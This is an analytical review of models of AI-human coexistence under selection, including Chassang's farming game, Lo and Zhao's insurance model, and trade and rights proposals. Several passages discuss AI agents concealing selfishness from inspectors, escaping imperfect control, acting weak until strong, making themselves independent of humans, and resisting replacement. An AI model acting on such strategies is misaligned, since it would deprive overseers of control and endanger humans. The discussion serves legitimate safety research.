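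For a regime to have any chance of lasting forever, its risk of losing power must fall from one term to the next, even if the terms keep getting longer. Suppose each term is twice as long as the last, and the leaders have a 5 percent chance of losing power during each one. Their risk per year halves with each term, so it falls roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is their time in power. They have a 42 percent chance of lasting a million years, a 15 percent chance of lasting a trillion, and no chance of lasting forever. If the risk per term also halved each time, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, their chance of lasting forever would be 90 percent.

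MacAskill gives several reasons to expect hazards to fall. Rulers who never died would not need successors, and citizens designed to approve of their government would not rebel. Once society had discovered every important technology, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power. These reasons address the main causes of past upheavals, so they make very long survival more plausible, but they don't show that the remaining hazards would keep falling. After the last important invention, an institution might have no further way to make itself safer, and its hazard could settle at a small constant.

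An arrangement might last forever without a singleton. MacAskill suggests that countries could use jointly designed AI systems to enforce treaties indefinitely. Separate powers might also coexist if defense were much easier than attack, as it could be between distant star systems. Whoever settled each system first could then keep it. Peace would first have to survive shifts in power like the ones in Powell's model. Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, ended when someone invented better ways to attack, so this one would have to last until no further inventions were possible.

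## Whether AI agents that share with humans survive selection

Unless one power controls everything, AI systems may keep competing for resources for a very long time. Suppose that one group of AI systems reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 percent per period, while an equally large group gives half of its earnings to humans and grows by 5 percent. After 50 periods, the second group owns only 9 percent of the total, but it has grown more than elevenfold, so humans receive far more than they did at first. Humans lose out if the first group can seize the second group's resources, or if total resources stop growing and one group can grow only if the other shrinks.

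### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favor AI agents that care little about humans. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet these conditions if developers customize them for different users, base new versions on old ones and copy whichever perform best. Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, an agent instructed not to break the law has fewer options than one instructed only not to get caught breaking it. Companies that use the second kind may do better, and their competitors may copy them.

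Hendrycks doubts that the usual evolutionary causes of cooperation would protect humans. AI systems would benefit from reciprocity only while humans have something to offer in return. Kin selection favors helping those who share one's traits, and AI systems resemble one another more than they resemble humans. Group selection would help humans only if groups that include them did better than groups of AIs alone.

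Hendrycks also argues that "complete altruism is evolutionarily unstable", because selfish agents can exploit altruists. This is true in many games, but it doesn't imply that altruists disappear. In one-population Hawk–Dove, a population of Doves is also unstable, but selection leads to a mixture in which half the players still yield. Altruists die out if they do worse than selfish agents no matter how rare altruists become. Unconditional giving to humans has this effect, because the giver loses just as much when few others give.

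In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks human workers will be unable to compete with advanced AI, but human values might still compete because AI systems could work, and if necessary fight, on humans' behalf. These systems would have no disadvantage if agents with good values could copy whatever their rivals do, which is known as the strategy-stealing assumption. An AI that wants happy people and an AI that wants paperclips would then gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally used them.

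The assumption fails if a rival wants growth for its own sake. Such an agent might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which makes no sense for an agent that wants to use the galaxy. Coordination would not help, because an agent that values only expansion has no reason to agree to stop, whereas both sides in an ordinary arms race would gain by stopping. Good agents might also fall behind because they refuse to lie or have fragile humans to protect.

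Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, though the power to enforce them could be dangerous. Carlsmith conceded in answer to a question that the argument is "a little cheat-sy", because the rival is picked from all possible value systems. Real competition may never produce that rival.

### Breeding or natural selection

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. The traits that selection favors therefore depend on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated because developers decide which systems to build, release and retire.

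They do not claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", that is, copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources. The dispute is about whether developers will keep control, and what they will select for while they have it. The objection seems weaker on the second point, because developers who compete for customers select mainly for what those customers will pay for, which need not benefit anyone else.

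Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), three scientists who study the evolution of AI, disagree with Boudry about the danger of breeding. In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they also think that any imperfect control of AI reproduction will select for traits that escape it. If inspectors remove 90 percent of openly selfish agents but only 50 percent of agents whose selfishness is hard to see, each round of inspection makes the second kind five times as common relative to the first.

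In reply to a similar objection, Boudry and Friederich argue that an agent would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness on purpose. But random variation could produce some agents whose selfishness happens to be hard to see. Selection could build up selfishness this way only if developers missed it over many generations, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

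It may be hard to tell when breeding has given way to open competition. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but think regulators cannot act on it without measurable thresholds.

### The farming game

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, considers a future in which humans have lost this control. Humans write the initial principles that AI agents follow, which then change through mutation and selection. Chassang asks whether the agents can police one another well enough to keep providing for humans.

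In the model, each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. Barley farms and hops farms meet in random pairs. If both agree to trade, each ends up with one unit of beer; otherwise, neither gets any. A farm can send a share *s* of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. As old farms close, new ones open. Each new farm inherits the principles of an existing farm, chosen with probability proportional to what that farm invested.

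Every farm can see its partner's principles before it decides whether to trade. The main types are as follows.

| Type | Shares with humans | Trades with |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | No | Anyone |
| Altruist | Yes | Anyone |
| First-order enforcer | Yes | Farms that share |
| Second-order enforcer | Yes | Farms that trade only with sharers |
| Norm enforcer | Yes | Farms that follow all of its own principles, including this one |

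Chassang first introduces a few mutants into a large population and asks whether replicator dynamics remove them. Altruists fail this test immediately. When *s* is 0.5, an altruist invests half a unit after each trade while a selfish farm invests a whole unit, so selfish farms take over.

First-order enforcers refuse to trade with selfish farms, so a few selfish farms sell almost nothing and die out. But no one punishes farms that fail to enforce. As long as every farm shares, an altruist that would trade with anyone does exactly as well as an enforcer, so selection does not remove it. If altruists become more than half the population by chance, a selfish farm can trade with more than half the farms. It then invests more than the sharers do, and selfishness spreads.

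Adding another layer of enforcement leaves the same problem one level up. Second-order enforcers would reject the altruist, but they would not reject a farm that had dropped the second-order rule. Chassang proves that this problem recurs at every finite order. No one checks whether others follow the highest rule in use, so a mutant without it does at least as well as everyone else.

Norm enforcers avoid this problem because their rule refers to itself. They refuse to trade with a farm that has dropped any of their principles, including the principle of refusing such farms. Let *u* be the share of selfish farms. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms and invests *u* on average, while a norm enforcer invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*). The norm enforcers do better as long as

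*u* < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

When *s* is 0.5, the norm enforcers can therefore withstand any selfish minority smaller than one third. The more generous they are, the easier they are to overthrow. The limit would be 47 percent if they gave humans 10 percent of their beer, and 9 percent if they gave 90 percent.

The result also requires that norm enforcers recognize selfish farms, which Chassang considers the model's most important strong assumption. An AI agent could display one set of principles and act on another. A rare selfish farm would trade and invest in proportion to how often it went unrecognized, and it would spread unless norm enforcers recognized it more than a fraction *s* of the time. If *s* is 0.9, for example, they must recognize it more than 90 percent of the time.

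Refusing to trade with selfish farms also has to hurt them. If a selfish farm could brew more than 1 − *s* units of beer on its own, it would do better than the norm enforcers without trading with anyone. Chassang likewise warns that agents cannot discipline one another if production becomes concentrated and integrated.

### What repeated mutation does

Norm enforcement fails the long-run test of stochastic stability. Consider a population of *n* farms that are all either norm enforcers or selfish, in which one farm closes and one opens at each step. The fixation formula for the Moran process applies here too. With *j* selfish mutants among norm enforcers, the ratio of a resident's fitness to a mutant's is

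*r*ⱼ = (1 − *s*)(*n* − *j*)/*j*.

With 50 farms and *s* at 0.5, the first mutant faces a ratio of 24.5, and the ratio falls below 1 when there are 17 selfish farms. Multiplying the first *j* ratios gives

*r*₁*r*₂⋯*r*ⱼ = (1 − *s*)ʲ × C(*n* − 1, *j*),

where C(*n* − 1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n* − 1. By the binomial theorem, 1 plus the sum of these products is (2 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability that one selfish mutant takes over is therefore

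ρ(selfish) = 1/(2 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹.

In a process that moves one farm at a time, the chance of takeover in the opposite direction is this probability times the product of all *n* − 1 ratios, which is (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹. So

ρ(norm enforcer) = [(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With 50 farms and *s* at 0.5, a single selfish mutant has about a 2.4 in a billion chance of taking over a population of norm enforcers. A single norm enforcer has about a 4 in 10²⁴ chance of taking over a selfish population. If both kinds of mutation are equally common and very rare, the population spends about 6 × 10¹⁴ times as long in the selfish state as in the norm-enforcing state.

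Norm enforcement can still last a long time. On average, about 425 million selfish mutants would have to appear, one after another, before one took over. At one mutant per day, that would take more than a million years. Doubling the population from 50 farms to 100 would make the wait about 640 million times longer. But a software update that made 17 of the 50 farms selfish at once would immediately give selfish farms the advantage.

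The same probabilities would apply to first-order enforcers if selfishness were the only possible mutation, but selfish agents can take over much more easily once altruists have replaced the enforcers. A single altruist has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over a population of 50 first-order enforcers, because the two types do equally well. A selfish mutant then has an even chance of taking over the altruists. Norm enforcers refuse to trade with an altruist, which cuts its chance of taking over to about 2 in 10¹⁵. Norm enforcement should therefore last far longer if mutations are rare, although both kinds of enforcement fail the long-run test.

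The payoffs are also less favorable than in the Cooperate–Guard game, where all-Guard is easier to reach but all-Cooperate gives everyone a higher payoff. In this game, two norm enforcers each invest 0.5 after a trade, two selfish farms each invest 1, and a mixed pair gets nothing. So the selfish state is both easier to reach and better for the agents.

Several of the mechanisms that help Cooperators therefore work against humans. Agents would move toward selfishness if they deviated deliberately in search of a better convention, or if they copied whichever farm did best. The σ rule for imitation on networks does not help either, because it would require σ(1 − *s*) to exceed σ. A group of AI agents gains nothing by sending beer to humans, and Chassang contrasts this with theories of human altruism in which groups that enforce sharing grow faster than others.

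### Sharing only when it is safe

Norm enforcers do very badly when they are a minority, because they give away beer while refusing most trades. Chassang therefore proposes pragmatic norm enforcers, which adjust their behavior to how common they are. One version in the paper uses the following thresholds.

| Pragmatic farms in the population | They trade with | They send to humans |
|---|---|---|
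| Below 50% | Anyone | Nothing |
| 50% to 85% | Pragmatic farms only | Nothing |
| 85% to 95% | Pragmatic farms only | A share that rises from 0 to 50% |
| 95% or more | Pragmatic farms only | 50% |

While pragmatic farms are a minority, they do exactly as well as selfish ones. Once they are a majority, they can refuse other partners without doing worse. They start to share only when they could give the full amount without falling behind. In general, they must not restrict trade until they make up at least half the population. They must not share until they restrict trade and make up at least 1/(2 − *s*) of the population. When *s* is 0.5, this last threshold is two thirds, the point at which norm enforcers start to do better than selfish farms.

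Under these conditions, a pragmatic farm never has lower fitness than a selfish one. A lone pragmatic farm is therefore at least as likely to take over a selfish population as a lone selfish farm is to take over a pragmatic one. If mutations in the two directions are equally common, then in the limit of rare mutation the population spends at least half its time all-pragmatic.

The theorem guarantees the pragmatic state only half the time because it also covers very cautious thresholds. Suppose that, in a population of 50 farms, pragmatic farms neither restrict trade nor share until they make up more than 98 percent of the population. They behave like selfish farms in every mixed population, so which type takes over is a matter of chance, and each type gets exactly half the time. With the thresholds in the table, a lone pragmatic farm has about a 3.4 percent chance of taking over 49 selfish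 ones, while a lone selfish farm has only about 1 chance in 10¹⁴ of taking over 49 pragmatic ones, so the population spends almost all its time in the pragmatic state.

Unequal mutation rates matter most when the thresholds are very cautious. With such thresholds, if pragmatic farms became selfish ten times as often as selfish farms became pragmatic, the pragmatic share would drop from one half to about 9 percent. With the thresholds in the table, the share would still be nearly 100 percent in the limit of rare mutation.

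The theorem assumes, however, that selfish farms trade with anyone. If the selfish mutants also trade only with their own kind, pragmatic farms are at a disadvantage while they are a minority, because the selfish majority refuses to trade with them. With 50 farms and the thresholds in the table, the same calculation gives pragmatic farms only about 5 percent of the long run. Chassang's general set of types allows for such mutants, but the theorem leaves them out. They seem quite likely to arise, since a pragmatic farm becomes one if it stops sharing but still refuses to trade with other types.

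Pragmatic enforcement resembles the strategy-stealing that Carlsmith describes, in which an agent acts like its rivals while it is weak and pursues its own values once it is strong. Humans must wait until then to benefit. In a population with 80 percent pragmatic farms, most agents have principles that favor humans, yet humans get nothing. If humans needed the beer to survive, they might die out before the pragmatic farms recovered. Chassang also tested pragmatic farms in a model that includes altruists, where they remained much more common than either kind of enforcer. But Chassang measured the share of farms that are not purely selfish, which includes pragmatic farms even when they send humans nothing.

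### A test with language models

Chassang also simulated the farming game with AI agents that read their principles in plain English. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made every decision: which seeds to plant, whether to trade, how much beer to send to humans, and how to revise the farm's principles. At the end of each round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them.

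Principles could change in two ways. Each round, the model had a 25 percent chance of writing a new principle for each farm in one of ten slots, using only what had happened to that farm in the latest round. The model then revised every farm's whole list, with instructions to keep existing principles and add useful observations, such as which seeds gave the best yields.

All 100 farms in a run began with the same set of principles. Every set called for farms to return at least half of their beer to humans, except that pragmatic farms could return 30 percent when their partner had no commitment to sharing. Pragmatic farms also relaxed their trading rules when the average share of beer going to humans was below 40 percent. The table gives averages over ten runs for each set of principles.

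| Initial principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| First-order enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than first-order enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades that total production fell. Pragmatic farms sent about 25 percent more beer than norm enforcers. With only ten runs each, the statistical significance of this difference is borderline.

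Sharing declined over time in every case, though pragmatic farms did better throughout. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started as altruists, first-order enforcers or norm enforcers sent humans only about 6 percent of their beer on average. Farms' commitments to humans became weaker or more conditional, or gave way to advice about growth and seeds, but few farms switched directly to pure selfishness. Refusals to trade outlasted much of the sharing, which makes a drift toward selective, selfish farms more plausible.

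The simulations don't test stochastic stability, which assumes mutations so rare that mutants appear one at a time. In every round, about 25 of the 100 farms had a principle rewritten, and all 100 revised their lists. Chassang chose high rates of mutation and replacement to speed up evolution and save money.

Norm enforcers could hardly have lasted at that rate. Three of the ten slots initially held their rules about sharing and trade, so each farm had a 7.5 percent chance per round of losing one of those rules to a rewrite. If every farm that lost one became permanently selfish, about 7.5 percent of norm enforcers would turn selfish each round. With 40 percent of farms replaced each round, even a very large population of norm enforcers would collapse if more than about 4 percent turned selfish per round, so at 7.5 percent no stable state would include them. This estimate is rough because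 farms that lost a rule often kept sharing, but it suggests that mutation alone could explain the collapse.

Mutation also probably weakened or removed principles about humans more often than it restored them. As Chassang notes, there are many ways to weaken or forget such a principle and few ways to rediscover it. The theorem about pragmatic farms assumes equal mutation rates in both directions. It also does not cover the pragmatic principles in the simulation, because a farm that gives away 30 percent of its beer when its partner is selfish grows more slowly than that partner.

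The four sets of principles rank as the theory suggests, but enforcement may not be the only reason. The altruists' principles mentioned returning beer to humans once, those of both kinds of enforcers mentioned it twice, and the pragmatic ones mentioned it three times, so one rewrite erased a larger share of the altruists' commitment. A run in which farms had the same principles but could not refuse a trade would help separate the two effects.

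Pragmatic farms also sent humans the most beer in tests with two other models. In ten runs with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the four ranked in the same order. With GPT-5 mini, Chassang ran the test once with each of two ways of choosing which principle to rewrite, and first-order enforcers did better than norm enforcers in one of those two runs. The advantage of pragmatic principles therefore seems more robust than the advantage of norm enforcement over simpler rules. None of these runs had a mutation rate low enough to show whether pragmatic sharing can last.

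## Whether dependence on humans keeps both populations alive

Chassang's farms have to police one another because humans can no longer reward or punish them. Humans today can do both, since AI systems rely on chips, electricity and repairs that people supply. Some writers expect this dependence to protect us. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule over people but said they "will treat us kindly", because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a modern version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, where they argue that a superintelligent AI would presumably recognize that it depends on humans and try to preserve them.

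Both versions apply only while machines need people. Butler expected machines to stop depending entirely on people once they could reproduce by themselves, and noticed that people had an interest in bringing this about. Richards and colleagues grant that an AI might decide to kill us if mining, shipping, chip factories and power plants all ran without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand itself even if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

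Even while AI systems need humans, competition may not favor the systems that help people. If helpful systems make people healthier and richer, selfish systems can use the same power plants and repair crews without contributing anything. Helpful behavior survives competition only if it gives some advantage to the systems that help.

### Help as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT find that disasters can give AI an advantage from helping humans. Copies of an AI model share weights, hardware and power supplies, so a single failure can stop all of them. If humans then repair mainly the copies that have been helping them, helping is a disadvantage in normal times but makes a copy more likely to be repaired after a failure.

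The model follows lineages, which are families of AI copies that inherit the same policy, a probability *f* of helping humans. Each copy acts independently. Time passes in training and deployment cycles of three months to a year. In a normal cycle, a selfish copy earns enough to finance *m* new copies, while a helpful one spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on humans.

Each cycle, there is a probability *p* that a shock hits every copy at once. Humans then restore each helpful copy with probability *s* and each selfish copy with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their support. A lineage may also be able to restore its own copies, and *a* is this capacity as a fraction of human capacity. The table shows the average number of copies each copy leaves to the next cycle, counting a successful human restoration as 1.

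| | Normal cycle | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | *m*(1 − *c*) | *s* + *a* |
| Selfish copy | *m* | 1 − *s* + *a* |

As with the fluctuating payoffs discussed earlier, growth compounds, so selection favors the policy with the highest average logarithm of growth. If targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself, the part of this average that depends on *f* is

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*),

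which is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*. Suppose shocks have a 2 percent chance per cycle and help costs 10 percent of a copy's earnings. Selection then favors helping 20 percent of the time. After 50 cycles that include one shock, a lineage with this policy is about 13 times as large as one that always helps. A lineage that never helps dies out in the shock.

When targeting is imperfect or lineages can restore themselves, the selected share of help becomes

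*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of help as insurance. Leakage comes from selfish copies that humans restore anyway, and substitution comes from restoration that the lineage provides for itself. With 90 percent accuracy, leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12, which reduces the selected share from 20 percent to about 8 percent. The next table applies the formula to other cases with the same shock probability and cost.

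| Accuracy of human targeting | No self-restoration | 5% of human capacity | 10% of human capacity | 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Humans could also reward helpful copies in normal times. If they do this with 90 percent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's normal earnings is enough to make every copy help. But the average helpful copy then receives 11.25 percent of its normal earnings for help that costs it 10 percent, so humans are in effect buying the help and can do so only while they can afford it.

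### How the incentive disappears

Without such rewards, selection favors helping humans only if accuracy and dependence are both high enough. In the example, selection favors giving no help when accuracy is below about 85.5 percent, even if the lineage depends on humans completely. With perfect accuracy, help disappears once a lineage's own capacity reaches about 20 percent of human capacity, and with 90 percent accuracy it disappears at about 6 percent. The incentive to help would therefore probably end well before AI reached full self-sufficiency, the point that Cotra and Lee try to date.

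Selection can also push lineages toward independence from humans. Suppose a lineage can divert earnings either to helping humans or to equipment for restoring itself. Lo and Zhao show that it puts all the diverted earnings into whichever buys more restoration per unit spent, so a small improvement in the equipment can abruptly end its help to humans. With perfect targeting and the numbers above, the lineage spends 2 percent of its earnings on protection whether that goes to helping humans or to equipment.

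Help can fade even if the technology stays the same, because a growing AI population may have to share a limited supply of human repair work. If a lineage's own capacity starts at 1 percent of human capacity per copy, help disappears once the AI population has grown about twentyfold. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human support. Otherwise, shocks can shrink the AI population enough for help to return. Sharing dilutes repairs that take work on each machine, but not a software patch that repairs every copy at once.

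Humans may also stop directing their support to the systems that help them. Checking which systems have helped takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the help it encourages. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who restore copies indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally, the checkers have fewer descendants and gradually disappear, much as Chassang's first-order enforcers can give way to altruists. If the checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can spread, but only if they start as a large enough share of the population. In the example, at least 71 percent of people would have to check perfectly before selection favored any help.

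This seems the easiest of the problems to solve. In the model, checking is a trait that people inherit, so it changes only from one human generation to the next. A government could pay inspectors out of taxes, so that everyone would share the cost as well as the benefit. It would still have to keep paying them during long periods without a shock.

### Some help may not be enough

A lineage that helps 15 percent of the time might still do humans more harm than good. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows, per generation, at the rate

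*g* + *E*[*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*].

Here *g* is how fast humans would grow without AI, *b* is the benefit of helpful activity and *d* is the damage from selfish activity. *E* is humans' exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI copies per person. If AI keeps outgrowing humans and *E* approaches a maximum, humans survive only if *f* exceeds the required share

(*d* − *g*/*E*ₘₐₓ)/(*b* + *d*).

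If *g* is 0.2, *E*ₘₐₓ is 1, and *b* and *d* are both 0.5, the required share of helpful activity is 30 percent. With perfect targeting and self-restoration at 5 percent of human capacity, selection favors only 15 percent. AI never stops helping, but the human growth rate eventually falls to about −0.15, so the population shrinks by 14 percent per generation. A population of eight billion would take about 150 generations, or roughly 4,000 years, to fall to a single person. The decline would be faster if a smaller population could do less to repair AI systems, because AI would then help less. If exposure had no maximum, natural growth would eventually stop mattering, and humans would survive only if helpful activity did at least 5.6 times as much good as selfish activity did damage.

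Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration and found that AI helped enough in only 2.4 percent of them. When humans also rewarded helpful copies with 20 percent of normal earnings, the figure rose to 36.4 percent. These percentages are not chances of survival, because nobody knows how likely the various combinations are. The exercise also assumes that AI cannot restore itself at all, and under that assumption AI cannot drive the human population to zero in the model, even if it helps too little.

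### The same parameters with different luck

If AI cannot repair itself, and humans can repair fewer copies as their own population falls, selfish AI activity can still make humans decline. But with fewer humans to repair AI, the next shocks shrink the AI population, and humans can recover. In one simulation that assumes 80 percent accuracy, AI helps 20 percent of the time, but humans need it to help 32 percent of the time, and the two populations fall and recover in turn. Butler's conjecture holds in a weak sense, because dependence keeps humans from being eliminated but does not make AI helpful enough for them to thrive.

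Even this protection is weaker than it sounds. The theorem sets no minimum size for the human population, and the equations allow a recovery from a thousandth of a person, whereas real extinction is permanent. The protection also depends on how many people AI needs. Cotra raises the possibility that an AI population could get by with thousands of humans, whom it might direct through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions. On either estimate, most of humanity could die before AI had trouble with repairs.

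When AI can restore itself, the outcome may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao simulated two histories with the same parameters and starting populations. Shocks had a 10 percent chance per cycle, help cost 20 percent, humans' targeting was 98 percent accurate, and AI had some capacity to restore itself. In both histories, AI at first helped less than the required 32 percent of the time, but there was so little AI per person that the human population kept growing.

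- In one history, five shocks hit AI during the first human generation. They slowed AI's growth, which gave humans time to build up their repair capacity. By the fourth generation AI was helping more than the required amount, and from then on humans grew without limit.
- In the other history, only one shock hit AI during the first generation. AI became abundant before it was helpful enough, and humans began to decline. As they lost repair capacity, AI helped less and eventually not at all, and the human population shrank toward zero.

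Under the formula, AI in these simulations helps enough once human repair capacity is about 5.8 times AI's, and stops helping when human capacity is less than about twice AI's. Movement in either direction reinforces itself. AI became helpful enough within 10 human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 histories that differed only in their shocks. Even someone who knew every parameter and the starting state could therefore predict whether humans would survive hardly better than by tossing a coin.

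### What the results depend on

Selection favors help only when shocks are very severe. Suppose humans can restore a lineage to its previous size after a shock. In the example with a 2 percent shock probability and a 10 percent cost, selection favors help only if the shock would otherwise destroy more than 83 percent of the copies, even when targeting is perfect. An ordinary outage would destroy far fewer. Lo and Zhao say they know of no record of events that fit their definition of a shock, so the value of *p* is very uncertain.

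Another requirement is that copies of the same model behave differently from one another. A lineage spreads its risk by having some copies help while the rest pursue growth. If all copies act alike, it can't do this, and selection favors either constant help or none. Lo and Zhao derive a much stricter condition for this case. In the example, constant help wins only if humans target with at least 99.4 percent accuracy, compared with 85.5 percent when copies act independently. Even with perfect targeting, it loses once AI's own capacity exceeds about 0.6 percent of human capacity. This version may be closer to real AI systems, because copies that share weights are likely to behave alike as well as fail alike.

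The prediction of human extinction rests mostly on the equation for human growth, which Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive from an economic model. They assume that AI activity harms humans whenever it is not specifically helpful, but an AI company that cares only about growth might still sell people cheap medicine. If the damage *d* is smaller than *g*/*E*ₘₐₓ, the required share is negative, and humans survive without any deliberate help. But AI systems that took over farmland and power supplies could do far more damage than helpful ones could offset. The equation also assumes that humans would multiply without AI, although many national populations are already shrinking.

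Finally, AI in the model adjusts immediately to the policy that selection favors, which leaves out a long transition. Developers now control which systems they copy, so humans might begin with very helpful AI, although harsh penalties can favor systems that evade imperfect evaluation. In simulations, AI still helped at least 87 percent of the time on average during the first human generation after this control ended. The rate of help took a median of 12 to 45 human generations, or about 300 to 1,100 years at 25 years per generation, to come within five percentage points of its long-run value, which ranged from 20 to 48 percent. Help could therefore last for centuries even if selection does not sustain it, unless someone rewrote the policy sooner.

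These long-run policies also describe selection without foresight, whereas Richards and colleagues have in mind an AI that understands its dependence and plans around it. Such an AI might protect humans even when competition did not reward this. But it might also use its foresight to make itself independent, or to force people to make repairs.

### A theory with a single equilibrium

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, by Somyajit Chakraborty, reaches a more reassuring result. The model gives every person and AI system a level of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and gives AI systems a level of development as well. A single score for society rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and development, and falls with conflict. Society always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest:

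d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *Ax* − *νx*³.

Here *x* lists all the levels, *b* is support from outside, and the cubic term prevents runaway growth. The matrix *A* combines forces that restrain the levels, such as governance and penalties for conflict, with mutual benefits that raise them. If the restraining forces are strong enough relative to the mutual benefits, there is exactly one equilibrium, and society approaches it from every starting point. This is much stronger than the stability of an ESS, because it covers disturbances of any size.

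However, the equilibrium need not be good for humans. Suppose the model has one level for humans and one for AI, with no cubic term, and each level restrains itself with strength 1 and raises the other with strength 0.5. If outside support is 1 for each side, both settle at 2. If it is −1 for humans and 1 for AI, humans settle at about −0.67 and AI at about 0.67. The second equilibrium is exactly as stable as the first, and both meet Chakraborty's definition of coexistence. Stronger governance can also lower both levels. If it raises the restraint on each side from 1 to 2.5 in the first case, society recovers faster from disturbances, but both sides settle at 0.5 instead of 2.

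A more basic problem is the assumption that society always raises a common score. No one in this model can gain by lowering the score, whereas a defector in a prisoner's dilemma gains by reducing the two players' combined payoff. The theorem therefore shows that society would return to its equilibrium if everyone's behavior raised the score, but not that selection among competing AI systems would produce such behavior. Lo and Zhao take up that question.

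Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version with four variables. In it, 52.5 percent of starting points led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI, and 7 percent to a lasting state with little benefit. These simulations must fall outside the theorem's condition, which allows only one equilibrium. Domination was more likely when AI was highly developed at the start. Moderate governance produced a coexistence index of 0.99, compared with 0.32 with no governance and 0.35 with too much.

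The 52.5 percent here and the 52 percent in Lo and Zhao's simulations measure different things. Chakraborty varied the starting point and left out chance, while Lo and Zhao fixed the starting point and varied the shocks. They also define lasting coexistence differently. In Chakraborty's theorem, society returns to the same levels after any disturbance. Lo and Zhao require only that both populations persist, and in their main case of coexistence both grow forever, so there are no fixed levels to return to. An arrangement could meet their definition even if humans became an ever smaller fraction of the total and lived worse than they did before AI.

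## Whether bargaining keeps humans as well off as before AI

Most people who hope for coexistence want humans to live at least as well as they did before AI. Some expect this even if AI systems don't care about people, because both sides would gain from dealing with each other.

### The case for trade

Noah Smith makes the economic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion. Suppose some computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power as a doctor would give up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human. Economists say that the human has a comparative advantage in medicine, even though the AI is better at it. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would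 find more valuable uses for computing power.

The argument works only if something limits AI that doesn't also limit humans. Computing power could be such a limit, but it requires land and energy, which humans need too. If the energy that supports the doctor could run another AI engineer, its owner would earn more by selling it to a data center. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers fell because people had better uses for the land and effort that horses required. Smith republished the essay in 2026 with a new introduction that presented it as a case for laws that stop data centers from taking too much land and energy.

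Comparative advantage also doesn't determine wages. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that humans could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of their current pay.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts humans and AGIs in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company owns its systems and would replace one whose goals only partly matched the company's. The system would therefore resist, which would give humans more reason to shut it down. A contract to keep the peace would be useless, because if one side destroyed the other, no one would be left to sue. To make trade possible, Salib and Goldstein would let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Each small exchange would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more could make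 peace worth more to each side than destroying the other.

For example, suppose victory would bring an AGI a single gain of 10, while trade with humans brings it 1 per period. If the AGI values each period at 95 percent of the one before, trade is worth 20 in total and peace is the better choice. If trade brings only 0.4 per period, it is worth 8 and the AGI would rather attack.

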